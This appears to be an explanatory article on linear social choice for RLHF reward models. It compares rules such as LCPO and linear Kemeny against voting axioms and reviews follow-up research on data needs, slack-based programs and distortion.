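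Linear Kemeny fails PO, although the ordinary Kemeny rule satisfies it. Ge and colleagues give an example with 20 candidates in seven dimensions, arranged as one pair and six triples. A linear reward ranks candidate 1 above candidate 2 only if θ₁ > θ₂. It ranks the first triple in its usual order only if θ₂ > θ₃, and so on to the last triple, which requires θ₇ > θ₁. These seven inequalities cannot all hold. Each of six voters reverses a different triple, and all six rank candidate 1 first.

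The middle candidate of each triple lies halfway between the other two, so reversing a triple reverses three pairs. Each reversal raises the number of voters who disagree with the output on that pair from one to five, so the three together add 12 disagreements. Putting candidate 2 above candidate 1 reverses only one pair and adds six. Linear Kemeny therefore ranks candidate 2 above candidate 1, even though every voter prefers candidate 1, and so fails both PO and majority consistency.

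Imposing PO on linear Kemeny corrects the result on this profile but makes the rule fail separability. The best permitted rankings are the six voters' own ballots, which tie. Suppose the rule picks the first voter's ballot. Add a second group of three voters, two with that same ballot and one who reverses only candidates 1 and 2. The rule picks the first voter's ballot for this group too. In the combined profile, the preference for 1 over 2 is no longer unanimous, so the constraint no longer applies. The rule then picks a ranking with candidate 2 first, which has 32 disagreements with the voters, compared with 34 for the first voter's ballot. The rule also fails majority consistency, because eight of the nine voters rank candidate 1 first.

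The two Kemeny rules satisfy winner monotonicity, though Ge and colleagues do not address this. When a voter moves the winner a above b, every ranking that has a above b has one fewer disagreement with the voters, and every other ranking has one more. The current output ranks a first, so each such move reduces its disagreements by one, and it remains at least as good as any other ranking. If the rule imposes PO, any new constraint places a above another candidate, which the current output already does.

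Leximax plurality replaces Copeland scores with plurality scores, which count how many voters rank each candidate first. The plurality winner is first on at least one feasible ballot, so the rule always ranks it first and therefore satisfies majority consistency. Winner monotonicity holds because moving the winner up a ballot cannot reduce its plurality score or raise a rival's. Separability holds because plurality scores add up across groups of voters.

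Leximax plurality fails PMC, even when all rankings are feasible. Suppose four voters rank a, b, c, three rank b, c, a and two rank c, b, a. The plurality scores are 4, 3 and 2, so leximax plurality returns a, b, c, even though five of the nine voters rank a last. But b beats a 5 to 4 and beats c 7 to 2, and c beats a 5 to 4, so the PMC ranking is b, c, a, which LCPO returns. Leximax plurality also fails PO if a fixed order breaks ties. For example, if a single voter ranks a, c, b, then neither b nor c has any first-place votes, and alphabetical order puts b ahead of c.

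| Rule | PO | PMC | Majority consistency | Winner monotonicity | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximax Copeland | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LCPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear Kemeny | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linear Kemeny subject to PO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Leximax plurality | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In ordinary voting, the Kemeny rule satisfies all five axioms, so any conflict between them comes from the restriction to linear rewards. A linear rule can satisfy both PO and separability. One such rule finds the plurality winner and returns the most common ballot with that candidate on top. It satisfies every axiom in the table except PMC, which it violates in the nine-voter example. LCPO satisfies every axiom except separability. Ge and colleagues leave open which sets of axioms a linear rule can satisfy together. In particular, they give neither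 a linear rule that satisfies PO, PMC and separability nor a proof that none exists.

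## How have researchers received the rule, and could it be used in RLHF?

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted "Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" as a spotlight paper in 2024. The follow-up work below uses the paper's model and negative results more than it uses LCPO. Halpern and colleagues, four of whom also wrote the original paper, devote a section of their 2026 survey to the failure of PO but do not mention LCPO. Others have tried to repair that failure with methods other than LCPO.

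Ge and colleagues call their results theoretical and write that they did not aim to "outperform" existing RLHF methods. They offer linear social choice as a way for researchers and engineers to compare methods. Using LCPO to train a real reward model would raise several problems.

### What annotators would have to supply

The rule takes complete rankings as input, and nobody could rank thousands of responses. But for each pair of candidates, it uses only which one the majority prefers and whether that preference is unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these facts from a sample of answers. Alternatively, a developer could fit a parameter vector to each voter's answers and use it to infer the voter's complete ranking.

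Sampling works well when the majority is not too narrow. If 60% of people prefer a to b, the majority in a random sample of 131 people will be right about 99% of the time. If only 51% do, the sample needs about 13,500 people to be as reliable.

Unanimity is harder to establish. If 1% of people disagree with a preference, a sample of 100 will still be unanimous 37% of the time, and LCPO will then treat the preference as binding. Such errors can leave the rule with no output. In the original model, the constraints can always be satisfied together because each voter's own ballot satisfies them all, but this is not guaranteed when different people judge different pairs. With only one annotator per pair, every answer counts as unanimous, and LCPO cannot satisfy them all if they form a cycle.

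Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study what a developer can learn when each person answers only one or two questions. They treat the population as an unknown distribution of parameter vectors of length 1, and assume that the developer can sample many people and can find two responses that differ in any chosen direction. One comparison per person then identifies the average vector, which is enough to pick the response with the highest average utility, but it does not show how far people disagree. For example, if every vector is as common as its opposite, every question splits the population evenly, whether people form two opposed camps or hold views of every kind. Two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution.

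LCPO doesn't need that second question because it depends only on the share of people who prefer each option in each pair. One answer per person is enough to estimate that share.

Fitting a vector to each annotator takes far more answers. The embedding in Nasipuri and colleagues' experiments has 768 entries, so fewer than 768 comparisons leave an annotator's vector unconstrained in some directions. If the feature difference in a new comparison is not a linear combination of the earlier ones, the vectors that fit all the earlier answers do not all predict the same result.

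RLHF data also lack comparisons between responses to different prompts, whereas in the paper's model, voters rank all prompt-response pairs together. Counting Copeland scores within each prompt does not solve this, because an arbitrary tie-break between responses to different prompts can overturn a majority preference. Suppose one prompt has responses p = (0, 0) and p′ = (0, −1), and another has q = (2, 0) and q′ = (1, 0). Most annotators, but not all, prefer p to p′ and q to q′. The vector θ = (1, 1) agrees with both majorities. However, p and q both have a score of 1, and if the tie-breaking order favours p, LCPO puts p first. This requires θ₁ to be negative, which puts q′ above q, contrary to the majority.

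### When no linear reward respects every shared preference

LCPO can return no ranking if the voters' rankings are not feasible, and real preferences need not be linear in the features. Suppose the candidates at 0, 1 and 2 in the earlier one-dimensional example are short, medium and long responses, and everyone prefers the medium one to the other two. LCPO then cannot fill even the first position.

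Nasipuri and colleagues identify such cases with Gordan's theorem, a classical result. A set of required preferences is infeasible exactly when some of the feature differences, multiplied by positive weights, add up to zero. In the length example, the differences are 1 − 0 = 1 and 1 − 2 = −1, which add up to zero without reweighting.

A larger embedding makes this less likely. Nasipuri and colleagues show that if the feature vectors are in general position (roughly, with no special alignments among them), every ranking of up to d + 1 candidates is feasible, where d is the embedding's dimension. For a 768-dimensional embedding, the result covers up to 769 candidates, far fewer than a large preference dataset contains.

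### The number of linear programs

Ge and colleagues point out that LCPO runs in polynomial time, but with 2,000 candidates it may need up to 2,001,000 linear programs. At one second each, these would take about 23 days on a single machine. With 100,000 candidates, the maximum rises to about five billion programs. The actual number could be much lower, since a position needs only one program if the first candidate checked passes. A developer could also run the checks for one position in parallel, but the positions have to be filled in order.

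### Responses that nobody ranked

A reward model is useful because it can score new responses, but LCPO's guarantees do not cover them. Two parameter vectors that produce the same LCPO ranking can order new responses differently, as (10, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) did in the seven-candidate example.

Even PO can fail for new responses. In the same example, suppose a new response is at (0.1, 0, 0). The three voters give it rewards of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.02, and give c₂⁺ rewards of 0.2, 1 and 0.1, so all three prefer c₂⁺. The vector (1, 0.02, 0.01) also produces LCPO's ranking, but it gives the new response 0.1 and c₂⁺ only 0.02. It therefore ranks the new response above c₂⁺, even though it matches every unanimous preference among the original seven candidates.

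Hollender and Kraiczy define a stronger version of PO to cover such cases. It requires θ to agree with the voters on every direction in the embedding space that they all prefer, even if the data include no comparison in that direction. Any weighted sum of the voters' own vectors meets this condition if the weights are non-negative and the sum is not zero. A developer who knew those vectors could add the condition as a further constraint on θ, but the constraint might exclude the ranking LCPO would otherwise choose.

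The next stage of RLHF also depends on the sizes of the reward gaps, which LCPO does not determine. In the standard formulation that Halpern and colleagues describe, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β controls how strongly training favours high rewards, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If c₁⁺ and a* answer the same prompt and β = 1, training on θ = (1, 0.2, 0.1) roughly doubles the odds of c₁⁺ against a*. Training on (10, 2, 1), which gives the same ranking, multiplies them by about 850. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that a trained language model can fail to satisfy an axiom even when its reward model satisfies it.

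### One linear program with slack

Nasipuri and colleagues replace LCPO's sequence of checks with a single linear program. Each candidate c gets the reward ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c, where the slack ε_c is a correction specific to that candidate. The program minimises the total absolute slack. In each required pair, the preferred candidate must score higher than the other by at least a small margin η. Every entry of θ must also stay between −1 and 1, since a very large θ could otherwise meet the margins with almost no slack.

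The required pairs are the majority preferences, including the unanimous ones. If these form a cycle, the method orders the candidates by their number of majority defeats, fewest first, and drops the preferences that contradict this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers a to b, a has fewer defeats than b. The program always has a solution because slack can make any ranking possible.

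However, new responses have no slack terms, so their scores depend on θ alone. A second version of the program adds a penalty whenever the scores from θ alone don't meet the margin on a required pair.

The researchers tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system for group deliberation. Groups of five people had each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. The researchers sampled 500 questions, which gave 2,000 candidates. With slack left out, the θ from the penalised version reversed 1.39% of the required pairs, compared with 17.51% for linear BTL. The researchers did not run LCPO.

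The advantage depends heavily on the size of the embedding. The researchers repeated the test after compressing it to fewer dimensions:

| Embedding dimensions | Required pairs reversed, penalised program | Required pairs reversed, linear BTL | Unanimous pairs reversed, penalised program | Unanimous pairs reversed, linear BTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |
| 200 | 22.12% | 24.40% | 8.44% | 6.70% |
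| 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
| 768 | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |

With 500 dimensions or fewer, linear BTL reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the method designed to preserve them. This can happen because the method satisfies the axioms only when the slack is included, and θ alone cannot always satisfy PO. The required pairs depend only on which candidate wins each majority contest, so if the solver breaks ties consistently, θ follows a C1 rule, and every C1 rule fails PO on some profile.

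The researchers also scored each method on the same pairs they had used to fit it, so the results do not show how well either predicts new preferences. They restricted BTL's θ to entries between −1 and 1 and stopped its optimiser after at most 100 iterations, so an ordinary BTL fit might do better.

The results suggest that unanimity is common in small groups. The reported error rates imply that about a quarter of the required pairs were unanimous, whereas five people answering at random would agree on only one pair in 16.

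### Keeping the loss and changing the data

Hollender and Kraiczy look for ways to satisfy PO while keeping loss-based training, which fits existing methods better than a combinatorial rule like LCPO. They first show that a more flexible reward function is not enough. For polynomials of any fixed degree, they construct a two-dimensional example in which two thirds of the voters care only about the first coordinate and the rest only about the second. All the voters prefer (δ, δ) to (0, 0) for a small positive δ. Hollender and Kraiczy place the other candidates so that the fitted polynomial is close to −x − y, which ranks (0, 0) higher. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks.

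LCPO can handle the polynomial case. A polynomial is linear in its terms, so a developer could treat terms such as x² and xy as extra features and run the same linear programs. This does not work for a neural network whose hidden layer is also being trained.

The developer can instead change which comparisons to collect. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that loss-based training of a linear reward satisfies PO, even for unseen responses, if the feature differences have equal length and are spread uniformly over all directions. The result covers BTL and many other convex losses, provided that at least two voters have different directions. With such data, if the length of θ is fixed, each voter's loss depends only on the angle between θ and that voter's vector, and falls as that angle shrinks. If θ reverses a direction that everyone prefers, rotating θ towards that direction can reduce its angle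 to every voter's vector, so θ cannot be optimal.

A developer can easily make the feature differences equal in length by dividing each one by its length before computing the loss. Without this step, BTL can fail PO even if the directions are uniform. Covering all directions evenly is much harder in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the comparisons or collecting more, but leave open how many comparisons would be enough.

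PMC still fails with uniform data, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether the axiom is desirable. Suppose a share p of the votes comes from one direction and the rest from another. PMC requires the output to jump from the second direction to the first as p rises past 50%, but a developer may prefer a gradual change.

They also propose treating written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as the voters. This would remove much of LCPO's information problem, because an AI judge can easily compare every pair of responses under each principle. With only three voters, unanimity is also simple to check. But majority voting is a questionable way to combine principles. Accurate instructions for making a poison could beat a refusal on helpfulness and honesty, and so win two votes to one, however harmful they are.

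### Majority labels with unrestricted rewards

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* is more favourable to standard practice. It assumes that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses and that each response can have any reward. Standard RLHF then satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency, because every contest is won 1–0 and so the Borda count, which BTL follows, gives the same order as the Copeland score.

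In this result, however, the "majority" on each pair is a single person. If 60% of people prefer a to b, a randomly chosen annotator will choose b 40% of the time, and the theorem then requires the reward model to rank b above a. The result shows that RLHF follows the labels it receives, which may differ from what most people prefer. PO can also fail under this assumption, because the labels may form a cycle, and BTL then gives the responses in the cycle equal rewards.

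When several annotators judge each pair, the paper recommends training on their majority vote, which it presents as a simpler alternative to LCPO. With complete rankings and unrestricted rewards, this satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems already reduce annotators' answers to majority labels before training.

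The simplicity comes from dropping the linearity restriction that LCPO was designed to handle. If each response's score can be set independently, the scores of the ranked responses can't be used to predict the score of a new one. With a linear reward, the same majority-vote loss satisfies PMC but fails PO.

### Welfare as a different standard

In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) use the linear model to study how much total utility a voting rule can lose because it uses only rankings. They measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest total utility any candidate could provide to the total utility of the rule's choice. They assume that each voter's and each candidate's vector has non-negative entries that add up to 1, and that each voter's vector is a non-negative combination of the candidates' vectors.

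Their distortion bounds depend only on the embedding's dimension d, not on the number of candidates or voters. The best randomized rule has distortion of order √d, while the best deterministic rule has distortion between order d² and order d³.

A simple deterministic rule achieves the d³ bound. For each coordinate, it shortlists the candidate with the largest entry, then picks the candidate that the most voters rank first among those shortlisted. Every voter has some coordinate of at least 1/d, and the candidate shortlisted for that coordinate also has an entry of at least 1/d there, so each voter's favourite on the shortlist gives that voter a utility of at least 1/d². The shortlist has at most d candidates, so the winner is the favourite of at least n/d of the n voters. The winner therefore gives the voters a total utility of at least n/d³, and no candidate can give them more than n.

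LCPO has no such bound, even in four dimensions. In one example, the candidates are the four standard unit vectors, and three voters each have a different favourite among the first three. Each voter gives their favourite a utility of 0.97, the fourth candidate 0.02, and the other two 0.01 between them. The fourth candidate beats every rival by two votes to one, so LCPO ranks it first. Its total utility is 0.06, while each favourite's is at least 0.97, about 16 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the voters' utility for the fourth candidate approaches zero, provided that candidate stays second on every ballot.
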